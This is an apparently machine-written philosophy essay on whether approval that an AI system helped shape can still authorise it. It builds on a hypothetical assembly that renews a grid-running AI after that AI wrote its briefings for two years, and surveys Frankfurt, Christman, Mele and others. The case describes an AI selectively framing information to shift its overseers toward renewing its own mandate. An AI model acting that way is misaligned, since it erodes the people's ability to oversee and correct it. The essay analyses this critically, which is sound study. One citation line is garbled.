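# Preference shaping by AI systems and the authority of the humans who decide

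## Deciding with preferences that someone else has shaped

Preference shaping means changing what a person wants, values, believes or attends to, whether or not anyone intends it. Parents, schools, advertisers and friends all do it, and now AI systems do too. Some of the people whose preferences these systems shape also have the formal right to decide what the systems may do. If a system helped shape a person's approval of it, is that approval still the person's own, and does it count as permission?

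In a hypothetical case, an assembly of 100 citizens must either renew or withdraw an AI system's mandate to run a power grid. The same system has written the assembly's briefings for two years, and in that time support for renewal has risen from 35 members to 80. Nobody threatened the members or told them anything they can show to be false.

So at least 45 members have changed their minds. They may have learned from seeing the grid run well, or two years of reading a single author may have swayed them. Checking the briefings one at a time might not show which. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about chatbots that users treat as confidants. In the harmful cases it discusses, each reply was fluent, warm and appropriate on its own, and the harm came from the cumulative effect of the replies on the user's beliefs, attachments and capacity to act. Similarly,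 every briefing the assembly received could be accurate while the series as a whole was lopsided.

### Preferences, beliefs and attention

A preference is about how the world ought to be, while a belief is about how it is. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) rely on this distinction in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, where they call for a science of how AI changes what people like and want. Attention is separate from both and determines which considerations come to mind when a person decides. The briefings could have influenced any of the three.

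Suppose the members' preferences have changed. Two years ago most of them cared more about having engineers who could overrule the system than about cutting an hour from the yearly outages. Briefing after briefing then opened with what an outage means for a patient on dialysis at home, and the members now rank the two the other way round. Suppose their beliefs have changed too, and they now think human operators would cause twice as many blackouts. Every figure behind that belief is correct, but the comparison always used the worst winter of the old control room. Suppose, finally, that their attention has shifted because the cost of ending the mandate appeared only in annexes and never in a summary. The members have stopped thinking about that cost, so they have no opinion about it, right or wrong.

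The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Anyone with the grid's records can correct the belief about blackouts. A chairperson can put the cost of withdrawal at the top of the agenda and see whether votes change. The changed preference has no comparable remedy, since no record shows how much a household ought to value human control of the switch. The changes also overlap in practice. A person who hears mostly about outages will probably come to care more about them, and in *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think it plausible that lasting shifts in attention alter what people seek.

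### The right to decide and a decision of one's own

The assembly is the nominal decision-maker, meaning it has the formal right to decide, whether or not it controls the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal must pick a project, and a subordinate investigates the options. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. The principal picks her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing without information would probably be worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

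If the assembly is the principal, *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the system settles 81% of decisions, even though the assembly keeps every formal right, including the right to overrule. Rubber-stamping is the best policy for a badly informed principal, provided that the two sides' interests overlap enough.

Aghion and Tirole measure that overlap with a congruence parameter, α, which is the share of the principal's best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. They hold α fixed, though they note that a principal might raise it by carefully recruiting or training subordinates. In the grid case, the subordinate can instead raise α by changing what the principal wants. The assembly would then like the system's proposals more and more, even though the system had become no better at serving the members' original aims.

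Better information would not remove this difficulty. An assembly could hire its own engineers, read every log and overrule the system twice a year, and so have real authority in the economists' sense, while judging everything by preferences it took from the briefings. It would still be doubtful whether the members govern themselves when they act on those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person in this condition to a political leader who holds office but lacks power. The comparison is limited because, unlike a president who takes orders from an army, a person driven by her own motives is not controlled by a second party, and it is hard to say in what sense the motives are not hers.

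Personal autonomy means governing oneself by desires and values that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers usually set two kinds of conditions for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competence and authenticity. Competence includes capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and freedom from debilitating pathology and systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns how a person relates to her desires, and accounts of it often require that she can reflect on and endorse them.

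The assembly seems to do well on competence, since its members read, argue and vote, but competence can decay with disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats competence as supporting both authenticity and the freedom to act on one's choices. It cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% within three months of getting AI support. Citizens who have read only summaries for two years may likewise have lost some of their ability to question them.

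Authenticity is harder to judge. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) sets out the philosopher John Christman's version. A value is authentic if, after sustained critical reflection, the person would not feel alienated from it, that is, find it incompatible with her sense of who she has been over time. The reflection must take place in a range of conditions, include how she came by the value, and be free of distortion. A member who learns why the briefings always opened with the dialysis patient might say that she is glad somebody finally made her think about such people, or that she no longer recognises her own priorities. On Christman's account, she is autonomous with respect to the new ranking in the first case but not in the second. Whether endorsing a desire is enough to make it one's own has long been disputed, and it is difficult to reflect without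 distortion when the system under review also supplies the material for the review.

The worry about the briefings concerns the members' autonomy, not their freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy, freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with the resources to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires themselves. The assembly is free because both options are open and nobody will punish either vote. A person can also lack freedom but keep the capacity for autonomy, like the hostage in an example from Rubel and colleagues, who could exercise that capacity on release. Showing that the assembly could have voted otherwise therefore answers a question about freedom but doesn't resolve the worry about the briefings.

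The doubt also concerns only this vote. Philosophers distinguish a person's autonomy in general from her autonomy with respect to one motive or choice, because a smoker may run the rest of her life well and still be helpless about cigarettes. Likewise, the 80 members could be independent-minded in every other respect, so questioning this vote does not imply that they are incapable.

### Why influence alone cannot be the complaint

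Nobody forms preferences in isolation. As the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed, people do not choose their native language, country or traditions, and they become aware of themselves only within these. Smaller influences continue throughout life. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology and economics that people often form preferences on the spot. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. After making a choice, people also tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, particularly if their initial preference was weak. Some of the 45 converts may have warmed to the system only because the assembly had already been living with it.

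Some preference shaping is deliberate and widely welcome. Moral education aims to change what children want, and public health campaigns aim to make smoking less attractive. If influence alone disqualified a preference, it would also disqualify the preferences that these efforts produce.

The size of a shift in preferences is poor evidence that something improper caused it, as a real case similar to the assembly's shows. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electric utilities asked samples of about 175 to 250 customers how to meet future demand for power, before and after a town meeting with expert panels. In Houston, the share who wanted the utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998). That is a shift of 25 points in one weekend, compared with the assembly's 45 points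 in two years.

Observers in Texas worried that charismatic speakers or peer pressure had swayed the customers. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) offers some evidence against this. The general pattern of responses stayed the same across meetings with different speakers. When one utility asked its participants more than a year later about a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, they still approved. Answers about values, such as the importance of having enough electricity, mostly changed little, although the importance of the lowest price fell sharply in some polls. Choices among energy sources changed a lot. In many of the polls fewer customers put renewables first afterwards, and in all of them more put efficiency first. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions, suggest that people had realised renewables could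 not cover the whole need.

This looks like learning, though the researchers who reported it had worked closely with the process and favored it. The conditions also differed from the assembly's. Texas customers heard rival advocates, and a committee of opposed interests approved the materials, questionnaire and panels. The assembly has only one source, and it is voting on that source's mandate.

A complaint about the 80 votes therefore has to name something more specific than influence. Coercion and deceit are the obvious candidates, but the case rules out coercion and any deceit the members could prove. Rubel and colleagues describe a subtler possibility, in which a manager keeps passing over an employee for promotion because the employee is so useful in the present job. In time the employee decides that management would have been unpleasant anyway. Nobody has threatened or lied, but the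 employee's preference has adapted to a restricted set of options. If the old control room had lost its staff during the two years, some members might similarly have stopped wanting what they could no longer easily have. Manipulation is another candidate, though its definition is disputed.

### Two simple answers

The central question is when a choice still belongs to the people who make it, and can still authorise something, if the thing they are choosing has helped shape what they want. To authorise is to give someone, through an act such as voting or consenting, a permission or power they did not have before. The system will run the grid tomorrow whether or not the assembly's vote authorises it, but it will have the members' permission only if the vote does.

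One simple answer is that any freely given approval suffices. It treats the members as adults and doesn't put an official in charge of sorting good votes from bad. The views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy calls coherentist also support this answer. On these views, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, however they came by it. Even an addict is autonomous if she doesn't object to her addiction. Any plausible minimum standard of autonomy also has to count most adults as autonomous, since equal political standing and protection from paternalism depend on meeting it. A standard that 80 ordinary citizens fail after reading accurate briefings is probably too high.

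People whose upbringing or treatment has removed their ability to question their attitudes pose a problem for defenders of free approval. Such people approve as freely and sincerely as anyone, yet many philosophers would say that their programmers govern them. Defenders must either accept votes produced in that way or add a condition about how approval comes about, which would make their answer no longer simple.

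The opposite answer is that any AI influence disqualifies. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025)

According to a paper on the ethics of social robots, when a machine steers users towards particular decisions, partly in ways they may not notice, their agreement is not consent, however much information they are given, because the decision was never truly theirs. Some of the public share this unease. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and many of them wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

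Incompatibilists about autonomy hold that people do not govern themselves when causes outside their control fully determine their motives. This view applies to AI and to every other such cause alike. If it voids the 45 new votes for renewal, it also voids the 35 old ones, which came from parents, newspapers and temperament. Anyone who wants to disqualify AI influence in particular needs a reason why it is worse than other influences, such as its concealment, its scale or the system's stake in the result.

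It is also unclear what disqualification would mean in the assembly. Suppose the 80 consist of the original 35 supporters and 45 converts. Without the converts' votes, renewal wins by 35 to 20. If the converts are counted according to their views two years ago, renewal loses by 35 to 65. Under a strict reading, everyone is disqualified, because the other 55 members read the same briefings, and some opponents may have hardened their views in reaction to them. Nobody would then be left to decide, although the mandate must be either renewed or withdrawn.

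Researchers who study the problem mathematically have found a similar pair of difficulties. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural ways to define what an AI system should aim at when it can change the preferences of the people it serves. Each either may fail to avoid undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

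## Whether endorsing a desire makes it one's own

The view that freely given approval is enough becomes more plausible if approval means more than voting yes. A member of the grid assembly can ask whether she trusts the system, and also whether she wants that trust to decide her vote. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this ability to take a position on one's own desires. He presented it in 1971 as a theory of free will, and writers on autonomy have since adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

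Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke or go for a run. A person's will is whichever of these desires moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire. For example, a novelist writing about a gambler might want to feel the desire to gamble without wanting to act on it. If she wanted that desire to move her to gamble, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. As Rostbøll (2004) explains in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Frankfurt regards these volitions, and not second-order desires in general, as essential to being a person.

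Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires he acts on, so the question of whether his will is free does not arise. The willing addict is glad that the craving moves him. It would move him even if he were not glad, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free, yet holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" and may be morally responsible for it.

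That verdict sounds contradictory, and Rostbøll traces it to two standards in the early theory. One requires the power to have had a different will, while the other requires only harmony between the will a person has and the will she wants. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later work keeps only the second. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) does describe freedom of the will as "purely structural". He calls a person wholehearted when she acts as she wants, from a desire she wants to act on, with no conflict at any higher level, and he thinks she then has as much freedom as anyone can conceive of.

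Endorsement also settles which desires count when a person deliberates. Frankfurt imagines being revolted by a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. He has the desire, but he thinks that because he disowns it, it gives him no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the same decade but added a condition he called procedural independence. *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin 1981) holds that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that their identification meets certain procedural constraints. The condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect, such as hypnotic suggestion, from those that improve it.

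### Acknowledging a desire and approving of it

Frankfurt and Dworkin both say that a person makes a desire her own by identifying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy points out that this could mean either merely acknowledging that the desire is part of her or approving of it. If acknowledgment is enough, a smoker who admits that the craving is hers would count as governing herself when she lights up. If approval is required, a person would lack autonomy with respect to much that is plainly hers, such as a quick temper that she regrets and for which others rightly hold her responsible.

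In his lectures, Frankfurt proposes something in between, which he calls acceptance. Once people consent to a motive, whether "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation", it represents them. This accounts for the quick temper, because its owner can accept it without liking it. But acceptance is also an easy standard to meet. An assembly member who had misgivings about the system, grew tired of them and stopped resisting its recommendations would have accepted her new attitude in Frankfurt's sense.

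Dworkin eventually gave up the requirement. In his revised view, autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. The ambiguity then matters less, but so does whether the person identifies with the desire. A member could have this capacity, never use it to examine their desires about the grid, and still meet the condition.

### Where the levels stop

If a second-order volition makes a desire one's own, something must make that volition one's own too. Gary Watson asked in 1975 whether a person might be a wanton about her second-order volitions, simply finding herself with them. A third-order attitude might give the volition its authority, but that attitude would then need a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If the series stops, something other than a higher-order attitude must give the last one its authority. In that case, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's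 *Autonomy* notes, the hierarchy is an incomplete account of autonomy.

Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. Critics found this unhelpful, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters) quotes the objection that such a "decisive commitment" is just a refusal to go up another level. Frankfurt then tried to show that stopping need not be arbitrary. Someone who has done a sum can check it any number of times, but at some point she accepts the result without reservation because she believes that further accurate checks would only confirm it. She might be wrong, as might anyone who finishes deliberating.

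The comparison with arithmetic explains why it can be reasonable to stop checking, but it gives less assurance that the person stopped in the right place. Someone who checks a sum ten times on a faulty calculator will also have no reservations. The assembly members are in a similar position if they test their new priorities by going back to the briefings.

Frankfurt later stopped appealing to decisions, since people can make decisions they are not satisfied with. He appealed instead to satisfaction, which he described as "simply having no interest in making changes". This ends the regress because satisfaction is only the absence of restlessness about the attitudes a person already has, not a further attitude that needs backing.

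Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now looks much like the wanton, who also does nothing about his desires. Frankfurt anticipated this objection and required the absence of restlessness to be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of her condition. But he had also said that she need not adopt any attitude or make any judgement. Rostbøll cannot see how she could evaluate her condition without doing so, and if she does, the regress starts again. His objection seems right. The assembly also faces a more practical difficulty, because successful persuasion of any kind leaves people content with their new attitudes.

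### When the endorsement is itself a product

An influence that can change what people want can presumably also change what they want to want. In *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), Irving Thalberg raised this kind of worry about people who act on an attitude they acquired through childhood conditioning. Marilyn Friedman's example, which Colburn (2011) discusses in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, is a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. On the hierarchical theory, the wish is her own and the reluctance is not, but Friedman thinks the reverse may well be true.

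A member of the assembly could easily be in a similar position. Suppose she still feels uneasy whenever the system reroutes power without an engineer's approval, but after two years of briefings she regards the unease as a superstition and wishes it would go away. On Frankfurt's theory, the unease is alien to her and the wish is her own, even though the unease may be the one attitude that the briefings did not influence.

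Friedman's remedy is an integration model, in which desires of different orders have to fit together and none has authority merely because it is higher. This helps with the uneasy member, whose attitudes conflict, but less with a member whose attitudes all changed together and now fit perfectly.

Procedural independence is central here because it concerns what has happened to the person's capacity to reflect. But Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of which influences subvert that capacity, and the briefings show why one is needed. Unlike hypnosis, they supplied accurate figures, which normally improve reflection, but the selection of figures may have distorted it. John Christman and Alfred Mele have since proposed conditions on how a preference arose that might provide such an account.

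Frankfurt rejects the demand. He says in the lectures that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage herself, "not the story of how we came to be in the situation". *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) quotes his reply to a critic, in which he accepts the most extreme consequence, that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be morally responsible for the choices that followed from it.

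Cyr defends this with a short story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, receives a neural implant built from the brain records of 4,000 dead men, and worries that his tastes and loves are theirs. He concludes that everyone is in much the same position, since they got their character from parents, ancestors and chance. Cyr argues that because nobody has existed forever, each person's first free act must have come from a character she had no control over. If this lack of control ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. Cyr grants that manipulated people have less freedom than others, since control comes in degrees, but thinks they can still have enough to count as free.

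The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks people must have chosen their own characters to be free. It does not show that all ways of acquiring a character are equally good, and Cyr's concession about degrees suggests they are not. Frankfurt's claim is also about responsibility, so even if the 80 members were fully responsible for voting to renew, their votes might not have given the system permission.

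### The fox and the grapes

People's endorsements can change without a manipulator. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster made the fox the model for what he called adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust what they want because they believe some options are closed to them, not because they have learned anything about those options. Elster thought this undermines their autonomy. Yet a person in the fox's position would pass Frankfurt's test, since she doesn't want the grapes and has no wish to want them.

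Rostbøll suspects that many willing addicts are like this. Such an addict believes that he freely endorses his craving, when he has actually brought his second-order volition into line with a desire he cannot resist. (Elster himself distinguished addiction from sour grapes, because the drug explains more of addiction than the mind's tendency to adapt does.) Rostbøll says that to identify such addicts, we would have to ask questions that the hierarchy leaves out, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Double. Does the addict know his own motives? Can he assess the craving impartially? Does he see what follows from his other beliefs, for instance that the drug will kill him early and that he would hate to die early?

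Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately plan their characters. Suppose the engineers from the old control room have all found other jobs, and replacing them would take ten years. One assembly member accepts that human control is unavailable for now and sets out to care more about independent audits, which the assembly can have. Another member never thinks about it, but loses interest in human control and comes to believe that the engineers were never much good. Both now rank audits above engineers. Elster observed that the unconscious process tends to overshoot in this way, usually by devaluing what is out of reach. The planner can adjust her wants exactly, and usually does so by coming to value what is available.

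It is hard to say how the unconscious process differs in principle from planning. Colburn finds three suggestions in Elster and rejects them all. The first is that the unconscious process is causal, but planning has causes too. The second is that it is unconscious, but then hunger and sleepiness would threaten autonomy every day. The third is that planners let their higher-order preferences shape their lower-order ones, but Friedman's obedient wife does that too.

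Colburn proposes that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that could be true only if it were hidden from him. The fox cannot keep thinking the grapes are sour while believing that he thinks so only because they hang too high. Colburn says the same of cinema-goers who want ice cream because the management flashed single-frame adverts during the film. Once they find out, they must either come up with another reason to want it or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

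The proposal clearly distinguishes the two members. The planner knows why she turned to audits, whereas her colleague would be unlikely to keep his low opinion of the engineers if he learned that he formed it only because they left. The proposal also suggests that some of the briefings' influence was not covert, since a member might know why they always opened with a dialysis patient and still be moved. It is disputed whether covertness is what makes a preference defective. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown what is bad about a preference that arises covertly.

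### Two members with the same attitudes

Two of the 45 converts are a nurse and a bus driver. The nurse spent her evenings comparing the system's forecasts with the outage records and looked up what other regions had done. The driver read the summaries. Both now want, without reservations, to leave the grid to the system and to have that trust decide their vote. If the simple test is sincere endorsement at a higher level, both pass. The test can't distinguish them, because it depends only on their present attitudes, which are the same.

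The test does catch some cases. Suppose a shopkeeper votes for renewal because she dreads blackouts, but considers the dread irrational and wishes she could set it aside. Like the unwilling addict, she acts on a desire she does not want to act on. But an influence leaves this kind of conflict, which people may notice and report, only if it changes what they want without also changing what they think of their wants. The members will therefore do better on the test the more thoroughly the briefings influenced them.

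Waiting to see whether the approval lasts would not solve this. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone who cares about something also wants to keep wanting it, and takes steps to renew the desire if it fades. A driver who has come to care about his trust in the system will want to maintain it, and the obvious way is to read the next briefing.

Frankfurt could reply that the test leaves nothing out, since the driver's trust is now as much his own as the nurse's is hers. Anyone who disagrees has to appeal to how each of them acquired that trust.

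## Whether the history of a preference decides whose it is

A historical theory of autonomy holds that how a preference arose helps determine whether it is the person's own, so the nurse and the driver can differ in this respect even though their present attitudes match. John Christman set out such a theory in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He accepts that outside influences explain everyone's values, but wants a way to tell which values deserve the weight that moral and political theories give them.

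### Christman's conditions of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while attending to how it developed, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
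3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The rationality requirement is weak. Her beliefs must contain no manifest contradictions, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers hydropower to gas and gas to coal, she also prefers hydropower to coal. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* lists uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education as Christman's examples of inhibiting factors.

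The nurse was aware of her change of mind as it happened and did not resist it. The driver never thought about how his trust was growing, so whether it is autonomous depends on whether he would have objected had he noticed that the cost of ending the mandate never appeared in a summary. If he would have objected, his trust is not autonomous. His inattention alone does not count against him, which seems right, since people acquire most of their tastes without noticing.

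The standard is the person's own attitude rather than an outsider's view of which influences are respectable. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, an assembly member with a crippling fear of machines might hire a hypnotist to remove it, and her new calm would then express her self-government. Christman also rejects Friedman's integration model, because manipulators could keep even a person's whole life coherent.

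### Mele's objection and Christman's revisions

Alfred Mele replied with the case of Alice, an addiction researcher, which Weimer (2009) discusses at length in *Beyond History*. After careful reflection, Alice makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she can't. The craving developed exactly as she wished, so it meets Christman's conditions. Yet she plainly does not govern herself in continuing to have it.

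Mele concluded that developing a desire autonomously differs from possessing it autonomously. He proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Christman told him in correspondence that the rationality condition should also cover the person's present state, not just her reflection on how the desire arose. Mele called this a promising step, but it doesn't obviously help with Alice, because her present judgement is already rational and she lacks the power to carry it out.

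Weimer thinks Mele's proposal is also too weak. He imagines a second addict who has enough willpower to quit if she ever decided to, but whose addiction stops her from considering the question rationally. She satisfies Mele's proposal, since she could shed the craving if she judged that best. Weimer therefore adds that a person must be disposed and able to reconsider an attitude when new evidence calls for it. This addition matters for the assembly because a member may have had good reasons to rely on the briefings two years ago but may since have lost the ability to recognise a reason to stop.

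In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman himself raises a further difficulty. He notes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. Under the 1991 conditions, a pupil who would have resisted the lessons is not autonomous in his love of playing, which is hard to believe. An assembly member could be in the same position if she resents how the briefings played on her feelings but is glad that she now cares about dialysis patients.

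Christman's later version, in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, deals with this. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments, whereas the earlier conditions applied to desires. Two concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value, and she must have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. The other three make up the authenticity test that Rubel and colleagues summarise. She passes it if she would not be alienated from the value after sustained, undistorted reflection on an adequate description of how it arose. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the value had no place in an acceptable story of her life.

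The pupil passes, because the test is now his attitude to playing after he has considered the lessons, not his attitude to the lessons themselves. The resentful assembly member passes too. Her concern for dialysis patients can be her own even if the system should not have produced it in that way, so a preference's authenticity does not excuse the method that produced it.

The revised test also allows for traits that people regret but still recognise as theirs, such as a quick temper, since alienation is a stronger reaction than disapproval. Quante doubts that Christman has settled how strong alienation must be. If only deep rejection counts, a member with serious and lasting misgivings about her new priorities still holds them autonomously, and the test looks too weak. If milder discomfort counts, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholehearted identification it was meant to replace.

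### Ann and Beth

Mele's own account, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, starts with two philosophers. Ann works long hours because she cares about philosophy more than anything else. Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has someone secretly alter her brain so that her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and with the same enthusiasm. The two are psychological twins, and no one could tell from their present states of mind which of them the dean had interfered with.

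Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Ann could weigh her devotion to philosophy against other things while it grew, and could have turned away from it. Beth had the same abilities, but the dean's procedure bypassed them and removed the values she would have used to refuse. Ownership of ordinary things also depends on history. If one of two identical bicycles is stolen, inspecting them will not show which.

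Mele calls attitudes like Beth's compelled*, with an asterisk to mark a technical sense. As Killmister explains, an attitude is compelled* when all of the following hold:

- it came from outside, in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life;
- she is practically unable to shed it, meaning that she cannot bring about the conditions in which she could lose it and they will not arise by themselves;
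- she did not arrange the bypassing;
- she neither has nor had other attitudes that would support it, apart from any that are themselves compelled*.

On Mele's account, the preference of the member who hired a hypnotist is still her own, because she arranged the bypassing herself. The driver is also more like Ann than Beth. He read and understood the summaries, and one bad winter might end his trust. The omission of the annexes may have bypassed his judgement, but the preference is still his if he can change his mind. Mele's account identifies drastic interference well, but it gives little reason to doubt a preference that grew out of two years of selective reading.

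Killmister objects that the account also applies to ordinary upbringing. Parents teach children to respect reasons and evidence before the children can reason about whether to, and adults can hardly shed that respect later. Endorsing it as an adult doesn't stop it from being compelled*, because a person endorses it by weighing reasons and so relies on the attitude in question. Almost everyone's ability to think critically would then be compelled*, which can't be right for a theory that treats critical thinking as the means of self-government.

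Mele's more recent work suggests a way to avoid this, although it concerns moral responsibility, not autonomy. In his main examples in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), manipulators radically reverse, overnight, the long-standing values of adults who were themselves responsible for those values. Early education doesn't do this, because young children have no such values yet. If the same distinction holds for autonomy, Beth differs from a well-brought-up child because she already had a considered view of how to live and the dean overrode it. This also fits the worry about the assembly, whose members had views about human control before the first briefing arrived. But their views changed gradually, and they took part in the change.

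### When the influence steers the reflection

If someone tells Beth what the dean did, she will judge it by her present values, which are the same as Ann's. She may well be grateful and regard her old evenings off as a waste. Weimer argues that Christman's later test has difficulty distinguishing psychological twins, because how a person would react to her history depends on her present psychology, and Beth's is the same as Ann's. He thinks only a theory based directly on what happened, rather than on the person's reaction to it, can distinguish them.

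Christman was aware of the danger. In 1991 he criticised a similar theory of Robert Young's because conditioning could be so strong that a person would still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. To guard against this, he requires that nothing inhibit or distort the person's reflection. Killmister points out that Christman lists manipulation as one such factor but doesn't explain what counts as manipulation. That omission matters in Beth's case because she can reflect calmly and at length, and the only thing wrong with her reflection is the source of the standards she uses.

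People assess their upbringing by standards they got from it, so a rule against ever judging an influence by standards it supplied would leave hardly anyone autonomous. Killmister defends Christman by distinguishing partial from total indoctrination. Someone who has absorbed one set of norms can still compare them with the rest of what she believes and values, and if she reconciles them, they have plausibly become hers. If indoctrination supplied everything she believes and values, then either those attitudes now make up her self or she has a true self hidden underneath, formed before any social influence. Few of Christman's critics would accept that such a hidden self exists.

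This defence works fairly well for the assembly. The briefings dealt with the grid, and the driver also has opinions about doctors, employers and salesmen that the briefings did not shape. If he learned that a salesman had left the running costs out of every brochure for two years, he would know what to think, and he can apply the same standard to the system. The defence would be weaker for someone who also took advice from the system about her health, marriage and politics, because she would have fewer independent attitudes to draw on.

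### Agents with no past

If history makes values a person's own, someone without a history should have no values of her own. Mele tests this with an imagined person, Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and with the ability to shed any of them. He sees no reason she couldn't be autonomous from her first moment. The philosopher Donald Davidson would deny that such a being could have thoughts, because he held that the content of a thought depends on how the thinker came to have it. Mele claims only that Athena would be a counterexample if she were possible.

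Mele also describes "minutelings", which are cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a normal adult's psychology. Each then lives for at most a minute. One wakes in a situation that calls for a morally significant decision, and makes it. Mele declines to say whether it is responsible for the decision.

Such cases threaten only theories with a positive historical requirement, that an agent have a past of the right kind. Mele prefers a negative requirement, that the agent not have a past of the wrong kind. Athena easily meets this requirement but Beth doesn't, even though neither did anything to form her values. They differ because Athena can shed her values and had no earlier ones for anybody to override.

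A negative requirement also places the burden of proof on the challenger. Anyone who questioned the origins of the driver's trust would have to identify something wrong with them, and the driver would not have to prove that they were good. Quante recommends a similar structure for theories of autonomy generally, in which people count as autonomous by default and others may challenge that status. This fits the idea that most adults meet the minimum standard. But it also makes influence that leaves few traces harder to challenge, because there may be no evidence to cite.

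### The person who chooses subservience

Historical theories are procedural, so in principle a person can autonomously prefer anything. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and counts any she does form as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* presents her as a hard case. If she looks closely at how her upbringing taught her to defer and remains content, she appears to pass Christman's test.

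Paul Benson made a related objection to the 1991 conditions. He described a gifted student who spends much time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that appearance determines worth. The idea is so ingrained that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. Benson later argued that autonomy also requires a sense of one's own worth. His example is a woman whose husband, a physician, treats her excitable temperament as an illness. Because she trusts him and the medical establishment, she accepts the diagnosis for reasons she respects and stops trusting her own judgement. She can still reason well, but Benson denies that she is autonomous.

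Natalie Stoljar argues that autonomy depends on the content of the preference. She holds that a woman who acts on false and oppressive norms, such as the norm that motherhood makes her worthier, does not act autonomously. Marina Oshana looks at the person's situation instead. She requires actual power and authority over the important decisions in one's life, so a woman who has handed all those decisions to her husband has limited autonomy, even if she thinks clearly and is glad of the arrangement.

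Proceduralists reply that such requirements are not neutral between ways of life. If autonomy rules out lives of obedience, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who embrace such lives have no authentic voice in deciding whether they are worthwhile. That would settle in advance a question that a free society should settle by deliberation. Proceduralists add that their own conditions are demanding, since they exclude endorsement given in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection.

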